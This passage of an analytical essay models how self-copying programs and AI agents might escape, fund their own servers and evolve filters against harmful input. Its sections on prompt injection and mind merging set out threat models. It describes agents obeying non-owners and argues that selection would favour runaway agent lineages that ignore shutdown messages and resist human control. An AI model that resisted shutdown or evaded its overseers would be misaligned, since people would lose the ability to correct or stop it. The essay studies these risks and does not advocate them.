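R + R² + R³ + … = R / (1 − R)

With R = 0.8, this is 4. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (Arinaminpathy and McLean, 2009) uses 1/(1 − R), which gives 5 because it also counts the original case.

Now suppose that one copy in a million carries an inherited change that raises R to 1.5. This variant can still die out through bad luck while it is rare. If each copy reproduces at a steady rate until something removes it at a random moment, a lineage that starts with one copy survives with a chance of 1 − 1/R, or one third in this case. The chance that releasing one program leads to an escape is then about

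4 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/3 ≈ 1.3 in a million

Antia's team assumed that the number of new infections varies less from case to case (a Poisson distribution). This would raise the variant's chance of survival to about 0.58 and the chance of escape to 2.3 in a million.

The next table uses the simpler formula. Its last column assumes that escape takes two changes and that the first does not affect R.

| R | Further copies | Escape if one change is enough | Escape if it takes two changes |
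| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 in a million | 0.3 in a trillion |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.3 in a million | 5 in a trillion |
| 0.99 | 99 | 33 in a million | 3,300 in a trillion |

Raising R from 0.8 to 0.99 makes escape about 25 times more likely if one change is enough, and about 600 times more likely if it takes two. Antia and colleagues emphasise this effect because a disease that is bound to die out can still last long enough to adapt. They found that the chance of emergence depends most on the original R, rises roughly in proportion to the mutation rate, and depends only modestly on how well the new variant spreads. A variant with an R of 1,000 would only triple the figure of 1.3 in a million, because its chance of survival cannot exceed 100%.

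Defences are therefore worth improving even against programs that would die out anyway. If people released 100,000 programs with R = 0.99, the chance of at least one escape would be about 96%, compared with about 12% if R were 0.8. Acting quickly also matters, because a variant with R = 1.5 has a 67% chance of dying out by luck when there is one copy, but less than 2% when there are ten.

The model assumes that hosts are all alike and never run out, that each copy's fate is independent of the others', and that R and the mutation rate stay fixed. *Emergence failure of early epidemics* (Breban, 2024) also treats the number of susceptible hosts as virtually unlimited. These assumptions fit software only roughly. The supply of vulnerable machines is limited, and one scanner update can remove thousands of copies on the same day. Both make a lasting escape less likely than the model predicts.

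The mutation rate could be wrong by much more, in either direction. Copying errors in checked files are so rare that they give a program practically no chance of escape. An agent that rewrites its own instructions might, once in a thousand copies, make a change that helps it spread, which would raise the chance of escape to 1.3 in a thousand.

A small extension of the model covers partial patching. *Evolutionary emergence of infectious diseases in heterogeneous host populations* considers an escape mutant that can infect resistant hosts, which are the equivalent of patched machines. Suppose a program has R = 2 when no machine is patched. If owners patch 60% of machines, R falls to 0.8. A variant that could also infect patched machines would have R = 2 again, and the chance of escape would be 2 in a million. If owners patch 90%, R falls to 0.2 and the chance of escape becomes 16 times smaller,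 because the variant has fewer chances to arise, even though its advantage over the original program would be larger.

A long run of failures is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. In one of Arinaminpathy and McLean's simulations, 6,173 introductions failed before a pathogen adapted, and only 0.16% of the outbreaks had exceeded two cases. Arinaminpathy and McLean also show that no number of failures can prove that adaptation is impossible. After a million failed releases of a program, the chance of escape per release could still be 0.7 in a million. At that rate, there would be about a 50% chance of seeing a million failures in a row.

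Boudry calls the long record of computer viruses a natural experiment. It is good evidence about programs that barely change by themselves, but not about agents that can rewrite themselves.

### Conditions that favour persistence

*Microbial Primer* notes that R depends on the population as well as the pathogen. For measles, for example, R can range from 12 to 18. A program's R likewise depends on the machines around it, and some common features of computing raise that R.

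Uniform software helps a self-spreading program spread, but it can also help defenders remove it. When millions of computers run the same software, a method of breaking into one works on the rest, much as a single disease can destroy a field planted with one variety of potato. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, a public library of JavaScript code. It stole developers' login details and used them to publish infected versions of the packages they maintained. Other developers' computers installed these versions because they came from the usual accounts. The US cybersecurity agency CISA reported more than 500 compromised packages. Because developers shared one central library, defenders could remove the infected packages there.

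Neglected machines lack the selection pressures that depend on continued human effort. Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 in October 2025, when hundreds of millions of computers still ran it. Those without extended support no longer receive patches for newly discovered flaws, but they still keep programs' memory separate and enforce access rights. The altered WannaCry worm was still spreading between unpatched machines a year and a half after the original outbreak.

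Unwanted programs can also survive because people fail to notice them. In September 2025 Google's security researchers reported that Brickstorm, a program used for spying, had stayed in victims' systems for an average of 393 days. It often ran on network equipment that cannot run ordinary scanners. People planted and controlled Brickstorm, so the case is evidence of how long unwanted software can last, but not of self-copying.

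Another reader of Boudry's essay argued that a feral AI closely tied to people would face selection for spreading but against harming its hosts. This is plausible if harm quickly leads to removal. If the harm is slow, or falls on people who don't control the machine, selection would favour harmless programs much less strongly.

People may also keep a system running because they are attached to it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users objected to losing the older model, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Their attachment delayed its removal from ChatGPT by about six months, until February 2026. Dependence can be a stronger reason than attachment to keep a program running. Lee asks what would happen to humanity if computerised banking suddenly failed. A program that became part of such a system would be hard to delete even if nobody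 liked it.

### Agents that pay for their own servers

An agent that could earn its own keep would gain from metering, which would remove its poorer rivals. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out what this would take. The agent's expected income must cover the cost of its model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. To survive the loss of individual servers, it must also start new copies faster than others take them down:

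λ_spawn > λ_takedown

If both rates are steady, dividing the first by the second gives R, so this is the same condition as R > 1.

In April 2026 Qu's team found little evidence that agents could support themselves for long in realistic conditions. They cited a 2025 test in which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of freelance projects. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the score is a poor guide to what agents can earn now.

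Dogariu and Pouwelse tested the rest of the cycle. Each server in their simulated network shares freely licensed videos and has a Bitcoin wallet. Every twelve hours it checks its funds and may renew its lease or pay for a new server. When it is about to run out of money, it sends what remains to the richest server it can find. In Spore.fun, a failed agent's remaining money went back to its parent, according to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025). In both systems, a lineage can keep resources that a member can no longer use.

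Starting with €10,000 and no income, the network grew to 33 servers within 25 days, and the last one shut down on day 153. Copying used up the money sooner because all the servers drew on the same fixed sum, which was enough for about 3,061 days of server time in total. A single server that never copied itself could have run for more than eight years.

When it had income, the network kept roughly 40 to 80 servers running for 510 days, until the computer running the simulation crashed. Dogariu and Pouwelse set the income at ten times the rent, partly because about half of the payments got lost. The run therefore shows that the copying works when money arrives, but not that customers would pay.

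Each server also inherited a "caution" value, with small random changes, that determined how much money it kept in reserve before copying itself. While servers were earning income, the less cautious half reproduced about 50% faster. When income stopped, they also died slightly less often, probably because the pauses were short. Dogariu and Pouwelse conclude that selection favoured low caution. But at day 450 the most cautious group made up 43% of the population and the least cautious 40%, so this one run does not establish a lasting trend.

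The network still depended on people. Every server checked a shared code repository once a minute and installed whatever it found there, so anyone who controlled the repository could have shut down the whole network. All the servers also came from one marketplace. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that a wallet lets an agent pay without asking anyone but does not stop an operator from switching off the agent's server.

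The same objection applies to Automaton, an agent that the developer Sigil Wen announced in February 2026 as the first AI to earn its own existence. Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* explains that the agent stops when its wallet is empty and can use any profit to fund a copy of itself. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?* reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that such agents rely on models run by highly centralised companies. An agent could avoid that reliance by running a model with public weights, but it would still need somebody's hardware.

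A program that runs out of money may not be gone permanently. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine agents that outlive their owners on a blockchain, a shared record that thousands of computers maintain. An agent that goes bankrupt freezes, and anyone can revive it decades later by putting money in its wallet. The R model leaves out this possibility because it treats removal as permanent. Seeds and bacterial spores can also survive long periods when they cannot grow. But a blockchain preserves records and small programs, and usually not the large model that an agent needs to think. If nobody had kept the model or a computer able to run it, refilling the wallet would not revive the agent.

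## Why a digital entity would need filters against harmful information

Scanners, patches and unpaid bills can end a program, but so can information it takes in, such as a message that makes it delete its own files. An entity that runs for years among other programs will receive many such inputs, so it may need filters, which are mechanisms that block, ignore or neutralise incoming information that would lower its fitness. An email program that blocks attachments from running has a filter, and so does a person who hangs up on a fraudster.

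The argument that lasting digital entities would have filters takes four steps:

1. If input can change an entity, it can change it for the worse.
2. Some of the input that reaches the entity will lower its fitness, either by accident or because another replicator benefits.
3. Lineages that accept everything will lose to parasites or stop copying themselves.
4. The lineages that last will therefore have filters.

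The first two steps are hard to dispute. There are usually far more ways to break a working program than to improve it, and anyone who can profit from breaking it has a reason to look for ways to do so. An entity could avoid the problem by taking in nothing that alters it, but then it could not learn. The third step is less certain, because a lineage might survive a lot of damage.

### Early versions of the argument

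Von Neumann ran into the problem while designing his self-copying machine. *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, which Arthur Burks completed and published in 1966 after von Neumann's death, describes what could happen if the machine built every copy in the same place. The second copy would overwrite the first or, more probably, the first would already be active and would disrupt the building of the second, causing an "unforeseeable class of malfunctions". Von Neumann solved this by having the machine build each copy in a different position, following a rule that kept all its descendants from ever touching one another.

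This avoids harmful input instead of filtering it, and works only in empty surroundings. Von Neumann wrote that the region around the machine must contain no other active organisms for reproduction to go on unhindered. Taylor is nearly right that von Neumann mentioned interactions between machines only as a possible source of harm, but the same chapter ends by suggesting that conflicts between organisms might drive evolution in his models and deserve study. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) credits evoloops, published in 1999, with the first true Darwinian evolution of self-reproducing organisms on a grid of cells like von Neumann's.

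The biologist Richard Dawkins extended the idea to minds. In *Viruses of the Mind*, he called computers "sitting ducks" for self-copying programs because they copy bytes so accurately and follow the instructions in them so faithfully. In *Mind Viruses*, Dawkins (1996) explained that viruses spread wherever there is machinery that copies information and follows the instructions in it. Cells and computer networks both have such machinery, and he asked whether human minds do too. A machine that neither copied information nor followed instructions would be safe from viruses but of little use.

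In a later note to *The Selfish Gene*, excerpted in *selfish gene tidbits 5* (2018), Dawkins admits that he once thought computer viruses unlikely because he assumed a harmful program would have to arise from a copying error. He had overlooked the people who would write such programs deliberately. A new digital lineage could therefore face well-designed parasites from the start, unlike the earliest living things.

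Peter Watts described the resulting arms race in his novel *Maelstrom* (2001), which he quotes in *Some People Just Want to Watch the Internet Burn*. In the novel, "viruses begat filters", and the filters led to viruses that kept changing their form.

### What counts as harmful

The simplest kind of harmful information is code that overwrites the entity. BFF's replicators spread by overwriting their neighbours, and the first one the team traced had trouble with stray zeros.

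A message can also hijack an entity's copying machinery without damaging the entity itself. Susan Blackmore's examples in The Skeptic (1997) range from the sentence "Copy me!" to chain letters that promise luck or threaten a curse. In December 1987, a program that drew a Christmas tree on the screen clogged IBM's internal network by mailing itself to everyone in each user's address files.

False signals work differently because they exploit a normally useful response. Some female fireflies imitate the flashes of another species and eat the males that answer. A program that stops copying itself when the disk is full would also stop if another program falsely reported a full disk.

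An entity with goals could also come across an idea that leads it not to reproduce. The Shakers, a Protestant sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and now have only a handful. An AI agent's lineage would dwindle in the same way if the agent became convinced it should not copy itself.

In all these cases, "harmful" means only harmful to fitness. A leaflet about contraception may be accurate and very good for its readers, even though it leads them to have fewer children. If a digital mind learned that its copies were slowing down a hospital's computers and stopped making them, it would have acted well, but its lineage might end. A false belief that copying is a sacred duty would help the lineage continue. Filters that evolved by natural selection would therefore protect the lineage, and might well block true information or good advice.

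How well a belief spreads does not tell us whether it is true, and Dawkins's talk of mind viruses makes this easy to forget. Times Higher Education made the fair objection that a theist could just as well call atheism a virus that spreads by flattering its hosts.

### How Tierra worked

Tierra is the best test of the third step, because both parasites and resistance to them evolved there. *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology* (Ray, 1995) dates the original design to the autumn of 1989. Ray thought ordinary machine code was too brittle to evolve, so he wrote a simulated computer with a more tolerant language.

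Tierra's language had 32 instructions, one for each possible arrangement of five bits, so any random change to an instruction produced another valid instruction. Ordinary machine instructions often contain numbers, such as the address of the code to run next, and a small error in an address can send the computer to useless code. Tierra's instructions contained no numbers. Programs located code by matching patterns, an idea Ray borrowed from molecules, which interact when their shapes fit together. Two instructions did nothing when run and served as the digits 0 and 1 in these patterns. If a jump instruction was followed by 0001, the computer searched in both directions for the nearest copy of the opposite pattern, 1110, and continued from there.

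Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, describes the program he wrote as the ancestor. It had 80 instructions, 48 of which were there only to form patterns. To copy itself, it did the following:

1. It found the patterns that marked its beginning and end, and subtracted one position from the other to get its length.
2. It reserved a block of memory of that length.
3. It ran its copying code, which copied all 80 instructions into the block one at a time.
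4. It split off the new program, which got a processor of its own.

The ancestor took 839 steps to copy itself the first time and 813 each time after that. The soup held 60,000 instructions. When it was 80% full, a routine Ray called the reaper began removing programs, generally the oldest first, though those that made many errors went sooner. Copying flipped one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly 3% to 8% of the ancestor's offspring contained a copying error.

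Ray also gave the programs some protection by letting each one write only to its own memory and to the block it had reserved for its offspring. Each program could still read and run the code of any other.

### Parasites and resistance

A single flipped bit could produce a parasite. In the ancestor, the pattern 1100 marked the start of the copying code and 1110 marked the end of the program. If the third digit of the first pattern changed from 0 to 1, the start of the copying code was marked as the end of the program. The program then measured its length as 45 and copied only its first 45 instructions.

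The 45-instruction offspring had no copying code. But it could search for the pattern 1100, find it in a neighbour up to a few hundred instructions away, and run the neighbour's copying code on itself. Such parasites typically appeared within the first few million steps, which took less than an hour on Ray's laptop.

The parasites harmed their hosts only by competing with them for space, and they had an advantage because a shorter program takes less time to copy. But when hosts became rare, many parasites could not find any copying code. Their failed searches counted as errors, so the reaper removed them sooner and the hosts recovered. When Ray put the ancestor and the parasite together with mutation switched off, their populations rose and fell in a stable cycle for as long as the experiment ran.

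The ancestor survived with no defence, so the third step of the argument is too strong. An undefended lineage may lose much of its territory to a parasite without dying out, because a parasite that depends on one kind of host declines when that host does. A parasite with several kinds of host could be more dangerous, since it could wipe out one and live on the others.

Resistance nevertheless gave programs a clear advantage. When Ray placed a parasite between two resistant 79-instruction programs, it multiplied a little and then disappeared. In runs where evolution was free to continue, 79-instruction programs dominated for long periods while parasites kept appearing and failing to spread.

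Eventually a parasite of 51 instructions got past the resistance. It was the 45-instruction parasite with one instruction replaced by seven others of unknown origin. Ray tested 14 other parasites of the same length against the resistant program, and none could invade.

Ray (1994), in *Digital Evolution as a Complex System*, adds that parasites could get past this kind of immunity by remeasuring themselves before every copy. This suggests that resistant hosts had been corrupting the parasites' record of their own position and length. If so, remeasuring was a filter, because it replaced false information with correct information.

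Some hosts went further and exploited the parasites. Copying code normally returns control to the program that called it, but in these hosts, which Ray called hyper-parasites, it passed control to the host's own reproduction code. That code measured the host again, which replaced the parasite's record of its own position and length with the host's. From then on, the parasite used its processor time to copy the host.

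These parasites illustrate the argument for filters better than the original hosts do, because the parasites ran another program's code without checking what it did. Ray's page *hyper-parasites* describes this as a vulnerability, which the hyper-parasites exploited to drive the parasites to extinction.

Once the parasites were gone, the soup filled with close relatives, and programs of 61 instructions evolved that could reproduce only next to others like themselves. Each relied on its neighbour to pass control back at the right moment. This made them vulnerable to cheats of 27 instructions, which later evolved, slipped in between them, took control as it passed and had themselves copied. A digital entity may therefore need filters that would have been useless in an earlier population.

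Parasites also had some benefits. Ray started one experiment with 20 sizes of program and no parasites, and only eight sizes were left after 30 million steps. When he added a parasite, 16 were left, including the parasite. Parasites also made copying errors that moved pieces of code between programs, and this could keep evolution going even without random mutations. A population that blocked every parasite would lose this source of variation.

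Ray had seen programs in games like Core War destroy one another on contact, so he built into Tierra the rule against writing to other programs' memory. That rule was Tierra's most important protection, and only the finer defences evolved, so Tierra does not show that filters would arise from nothing.

### What bacteria let in

Viruses have attacked bacteria for billions of years, and most bacteria can cut up foreign DNA. One common defence uses an enzyme that cuts DNA wherever it finds a particular short sequence. The cell protects its own DNA by attaching a chemical tag at the same places. The enzyme EcoRI, for example, recognises the six letters GAATTC. In random DNA this sequence occurs about once in 4,096 letters (4^6), so a virus with 40,000 letters would have about ten places the enzyme could cut.

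Sometimes the tagging enzyme reaches the virus's DNA before the cutting enzyme does. The virus's offspring then carry the cell's own tags and can infect other bacteria of the same strain without being cut, so one mistake can let a virus through the defences of a whole population.

Many bacteria also have CRISPR, a system that stores pieces of DNA, usually about 30 letters long, from earlier invaders. The cell uses these pieces to recognise the same invaders and cut up their DNA, and it passes the pieces on to its descendants.

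But foreign DNA can be valuable, because bacteria often acquire antibiotic resistance through it. In *Multidrug-Resistant Enterococci Lack CRISPR-cas* (2010), Palmer and Gilmore found that strains of a gut bacterium resistant to several antibiotics tended to lack a complete CRISPR system. That is only a correlation, but Jiang and colleagues found experimental support in *Dealing with the Evolutionary Downside of CRISPR Immunity* (2013). They gave bacteria a loop of DNA that the cells needed to survive an antibiotic, but the cells' CRISPR system was primed to destroy it. Many of the survivors were mutants whose CRISPR system no longer worked. Such mutants made up roughly one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 of the cells, so the population could lose its filter quickly when the filter blocked DNA the cells needed.

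### How strict a filter should be

A calculation shows why the strictest filter is often not the best. Suppose an entity receives 20 useful pieces of code and five harmful ones during its life. Each useful piece it accepts raises the number of lasting copies it leaves by 5%, and each harmful piece it accepts cuts that number by 30%. If it accepted nothing, it would leave one lasting copy.

| Filter | Useful pieces accepted | Harmful pieces accepted | Copies left | Copies left if harmful code is three times as common |
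| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Loose | 19 | 2 | 1.24 | 0.30 |
| Medium | 16 | 1 | 1.53 | 0.75 |
| Strict | 8 | 0 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| Accepts nothing | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without a filter, the lineage dies out. At first, the medium filter does best even though it lets one harmful piece through, because the strict filter rejects eight more useful pieces than the medium one does. When harmful code is three times as common, the strict filter does best.

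The same figures give a rule for a single piece of code. If p is the chance that it is harmful, accepting such code pays in the long run only if

1.05^(1−p) × 0.7^p > 1

Accepting a piece of code benefits the entity on average only when p, the probability that the code is harmful, is below about 0.12, because one harmful piece undoes the benefit of about seven useful ones. The entity should therefore reject code that has an 85% chance of being useful and a 15% chance of being harmful. If harmful code did less damage, the entity could accept code with a higher chance of being harmful.

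### Why no filter can be perfect

Better engineering might seem to remove the trade-off by letting in everything useful and nothing harmful. The computer scientist Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that this is impossible even for the narrower task of recognising viruses. *Cure of Computer Viruses*, on Cohen's website, gives the proof, which goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a program D that can examine any program and always say correctly whether it is a virus.
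2. Write a new program, CV, that runs D on CV itself.
3. If D's answer is "virus", CV does nothing further. If the answer is "not a virus", CV infects another program.
4. Either answer is wrong, so D cannot exist.

The proof shows that no detector can be right about every possible program. A detector can still catch every virus if it also rejects many harmless programs; a filter that rejects everything is the extreme case. A computer can also run a suspicious program with very limited powers and monitor what it does. Because any real computer has finite memory, the problem is solvable in principle, but there are far too many possible states to check them all.

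Recognising a virus is also easier than recognising everything that lowers fitness, because the ability to infect others is a property of the program itself. The harm a message does can depend on who receives it, since a message that helps one entity might ruin another.

According to Cohen (1984), a system could be protected from viruses only if it shared no information, could not treat information as a program, or limited both what it shared and how far that information could travel. Cohen thought only the last option was practical. The first two would be even less suitable for a digital mind, which could hardly learn from others if it shared nothing or could not act on what it read.

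### Artificial immune systems

The body faces a similar problem, because it cannot keep a list of every germ it might meet. In *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (1994), Forrest, Perelson and colleagues copied part of the body's solution. The immune system makes a huge variety of T cells and destroys most of those that react to the body's own tissues, so the ones that remain react mainly to foreign material.

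The computer version divides protected files into short strings and generates random detectors. It throws away any detector that matches one of the computer's own strings, and uses the rest to watch for changes. Suppose each detector has a 5% chance of matching any given string. To miss a foreign string only one time in ten, the system needs

ln(10) / 0.05 ≈ 46 detectors

Finding 46 detectors that match none of the computer's own strings takes more work as the number of strings grows. With S strings, the system must generate about 46 / 0.95^S candidates.

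| Strings to protect | Candidates needed |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 600 |
| 100 | 7,800 |
| 200 | 1.3 million |

The calculation treats the strings as unrelated, and better methods of making detectors reduce the work. But a large and varied entity still has more of its own material to recognise. Recognition is harder if the entity learns, because its own material keeps changing and anything new it learns may look like an intruder.

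Such a system can detect an attack nobody has seen before. General defences also seem to do well in nature. The University of Oxford's *World Of Parasites* reports that hosts facing many kinds of parasite evolve a defence that works against a variety of them, instead of a separate one for each.

### Instructions and data in language models

A language model cannot separate instructions from data as reliably as an ordinary processor can. A model reads its developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page as one sequence of tokens. Training teaches the model to give some parts more authority than others, but nothing guarantees that it will, so it can follow a sentence on a web page as if it were an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to eliminate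 it.

Filters for this problem have had much the same history as resistance in Tierra. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had originally seemed almost perfect, but the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. A defence that fails against someone who has studied it may still stop most ordinary attempts.

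Another approach is to limit what untrusted text can do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system in which one model plans the task from the user's request alone and a separate model, which cannot act, reads the untrusted text. In a standard test, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with a guarantee of security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The protection prevents some tasks from being completed, just as a strict filter rejects some useful code.

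Harmful text has more ways to spread when agents talk to one another. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes researchers' two-week trial of AI agents with email accounts and persistent memory. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and unsafe practices spread from one agent to another.

A self-copying lineage of such agents would start with weak filters, so parasitic text could redirect its copies. People who wanted to stop the lineage could use the same weakness, for example by sending a message that persuaded the runaway agents to shut down. That message would be harmful information in the sense that it reduced the agents' fitness, and agents that ignored it would leave more copies. Selection for better filters could therefore make the lineage harder for people to control, as well as for parasites to exploit.

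### Lineages that could do without filters

Very simple replicators may be able to reproduce faster than harmful input destroys them. If a program makes five copies of itself and harmful input ruins three-quarters of them, its lineage still grows, because each program leaves 1.25 working copies on average.

This kind of speed was an advantage in Tierra when conditions favoured small programs. Ray reports that self-copying programs shrank overnight from 80 instructions to as few as 22. The smallest copied itself in 146 steps, compared with 839 for the 80-instruction ancestor, so it could make 5.75 copies in the time the ancestor took to make one. Even if something had destroyed 80% of its copies, it would still have multiplied faster than an undamaged ancestor. Adding instructions for defence would have made it longer and slower to copy.

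A digital mind could not rely on this so easily. It would probably be large and take many resources to copy, so each lost copy would matter more. It would also have to take in a lot of information to be useful, which would expose it to more harm than a program that reads only its own code. The argument for filters is therefore stronger for digital minds than for simple replicators.

Protection can also come from outside, for example from an operating system or antivirus software. In *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability*, Taylor points out that Tierra's operating system carried out much of the reproduction process, and that copying is less vulnerable to mutations if the environment does it. But he notes that if the environment copied every program equally well, there would be no basis for selection between them.

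A lineage with good outside protection might lose its own defences, much as some crops now depend on pesticides. This could work well for a bred population of AI systems, as long as people kept protecting it. It would be risky for a self-sustaining lineage, because the people who run the outside defences generally want to remove such programs.

The argument is more useful if a filter has to be part of the entity. If outside protection and everything else that helps an entity survive its input also counted as filters, the conclusion would be true by definition and predict nothing. With the narrower definition, the argument predicts that defences will be stronger where parasites are common, and that an entity will do worse there if someone removes its defences. Tierra supports the second prediction, since the parasite that failed against the 79-instruction program persisted indefinitely alongside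 the ancestor.

### Whether filters make a spontaneous origin less likely

A replicator that needed a filter from the start would be much less likely to arise by chance. In a language with 32 instructions, needing five more instructions to be exactly right would make it about 34 million (32^5) times less likely. Many different filters might work, so the true reduction could be much smaller, but it would still be large.

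The evidence from the soups suggests there is no such penalty. BFF's replicators took over without first evolving a filter. The first replicator in an empty soup has no parasites adapted to it, so it can multiply before any appear. Later defences can then arise in any of its many copies. In such conditions, the need for filters affects which lineages last but has little effect on whether one begins.

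Darwin wrote in an 1871 letter that if a protein formed today in some warm little pond, ready to undergo more complex changes, living things would at once devour or absorb it, which could not have happened before there was life. A simple replicator that arose by accident on the world's computers would face a similar problem. It would encounter operating systems, scanners and programs that people had written to take over machines, and it would have no time to evolve defences against them.

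An AI system that began to copy itself would have an advantage over a replicator that arose from random bytes, because its developers would already have trained it to resist some kinds of manipulation. They would have chosen those defences to protect its users and themselves, so the defences might not protect its lineage, but they would give selection a starting point.

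## Whether digital minds could merge, and what would keep them apart

Another mind is a very large amount of foreign information, and a mind that filters what it takes in would have to let most of it in to merge. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) described how two minds might do this. They call the result a coalescence, a mind formed from two or more separate minds, in which anything one of them can consciously recall eventually becomes available to the others.

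### A split brain in reverse

The corpus callosum, a bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres, connects the left and right halves of the human brain. Surgeons have cut it to treat severe epilepsy, and afterwards the two halves can behave as if each had its own knowledge. *When Two Become One* (Zohny and Savulescu, 2024) describes a typical test, in which a researcher shows a word to the right half only. The left half usually controls speech, so the patient reports seeing nothing. But the right half controls the left hand, which picks out the object that the word names. One boy's right half wanted to be a racing driver, while his left half chose to be a draughtsman.

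Sotala and Valpola propose doing the reverse, which is to add connections between two brains until they work as one. They suggest using an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain's outer layer, the cortex. Each person's brain would first grow together with its own exocortex, and then the two devices would connect. Their proposal relies on three properties of the cortex:

- **It works in much the same way everywhere.** When researchers rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes to the hearing area of young animals, that area learned to process images. If one basic method handles every kind of information, engineers would not need hundreds of designs for an exocortex.
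- **Its regions settle on one subject together.** Each region has several possible interpretations of its input, and signals from other regions tip the balance. A dim shape might be a dog or a bush, but if the hearing regions register a bark, the visual regions settle on a dog. Sotala and Valpola think this process, called biased competition, underlies attention and consciousness.
- **Memories can move.** Long-term memories form first in a structure called the hippocampus and gradually become established in the cortex. An exocortex might take over memories in the same way.

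With enough connections between them, two brains would influence each other until they settled on the same subject. But each brain would first have to learn from experience what the other's signals meant, which could take months or years.

A direct link would probably produce a single stream of thought. An exocortex could support several by keeping each stream's short-term activity separate while combining the lasting changes that store memories. Connecting emulated brains would not require surgery. If one computer ran the brains of two people, Albert and Bob, a programmer could connect one of Albert's neurons to one of Bob's as easily as to another of Albert's.

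Merging digital minds would be harder than the split-brain comparison suggests, because the two halves of a brain develop together and have years to adapt to each other's signals. Zohny and Savulescu note that people born without a corpus callosum have relatively few problems, since their brains learn to use other routes. The opportunity to learn may therefore matter more than the number of fibres connecting the halves.

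The closest natural case to merged minds is Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins whose brains are connected at the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Each can report what the other's eyes see and can feel a touch on the other's body. They have been linked since before birth, yet they are still two people with different tastes in food.

Existing technology is far cruder. In BrainNet, a 2019 experiment, two people watched a game like Tetris and decided whether to rotate a block. A third person, who could not see the game, received each decision as a single yes or no through magnetic stimulation of the brain.

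For all these routes, somebody has to engineer the connections, and the minds have to spend a long time learning to use them. Sotala and Valpola argue that merging is possible, but not that it would happen by itself.

### Who the merged mind would be

Sotala and Valpola call the merger of Albert and Bob "Albob". Albob remembers both lives and may well feel like both men. Some philosophers think a person survives as long as someone later has the right psychological connections to them, and on some versions of this view Albob is both Albert and Bob. Other versions allow a person to have only one predecessor at a time, and under those Albob is somebody new and Albert and Bob have ceased to exist.

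Zohny and Savulescu think the original identities might survive in the merged mind if the merger were gradual, because each day's mind would closely resemble the previous day's. A sudden merger could break so many connections at once that it would be a kind of death. If Albert were a digital mind, a copy of him could merge instead while the original carried on.

Minds might accept the risk of merging to gain knowledge or trust. An economist who merged with a physicist could notice connections between the two fields that neither would have thought to ask about. Two minds with compatible aims, such as helping Finland's economy and helping Sweden's, could merge instead of forming an alliance, and neither could then betray the other. But two communists might merge and discover that one was a Leninist and the other a Maoist, and their conflict would continue inside one mind.

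The argument from knowledge is weaker for AI systems than for people. Developers can train one model on both economics and physics, and models can exchange text or tools without giving each other access to everything else. An AI system could therefore get much of the benefit of merging with far less risk.

### A global brain that nobody planned

Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, describes a collective system that could form without anyone designing the whole. Her Global Brain argument has four premises:

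1. AI keeps improving until at least one system is "hyperintelligent". Such a system either surpasses people at everything or is a savant, far better than people at some things and worse at others.
2. At least one hyperintelligent system becomes a global brain. It adapts, has many of a human brain's abilities, and includes or works with the leading apps and search engines.
3. People become nodes of this system, sending it information and responding to what it sends back.
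4. If all this happens, those people are part of a global brain.

The philosopher thinks the first and third premises are already true. She finds it hard to tell whether the second is, but expects it to become true within five to ten years if it isn't yet.

Companies connect their own services on purpose, because customers like a phone that works with their car. Nobody oversees how rival companies' systems affect one another, and Schneider fears that these systems could organise themselves into "megasystems" that no one controls or can even identify. The OpenAI agents that turned a software store into a message board in 2026 are a small example of unplanned coordination, although they all belonged to one company.

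A driver whose phone reports traffic to a map service, and who changes route on its advice, is already part of a system in Schneider's sense, but the driver and the service don't share a mind. Schneider compares a global brain to an economy. She does not claim it would be conscious, and she says it would not develop by Darwinian evolution. Her argument makes a powerful, unplanned collective system plausible but does not establish that a collective mind would form.

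The neuroscientist Christof Koch went further in an interview with Slate, saying that the internet was complex enough to be conscious in principle and that it might "feel like something" to be the internet even now. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci replied in an essay that Science 2.0 republished. By his figures, the world's computers had about 10^18 transistors, a thousand times the number of connections between neurons in a human brain. But he objected that if complexity were enough, ecosystems should be conscious too.

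Pigliucci also quoted two interviewees who were more cautious. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the internet had suitable parts but that its architecture made consciousness extremely unlikely. The physicist Sean Carroll pointed out that natural selection had shaped brains over millions of generations, and that nothing similar was pushing the internet towards consciousness.

Pigliucci is right that a count of connections shows nothing by itself. His suggestion that computation may not be enough for consciousness is harder to assess. He borrows the philosopher John Searle's analogy that a perfect simulation of photosynthesis produces no sugar. A simulated calculator, however, produces real sums. The two sides disagree about whether consciousness is more like sugar or arithmetic.

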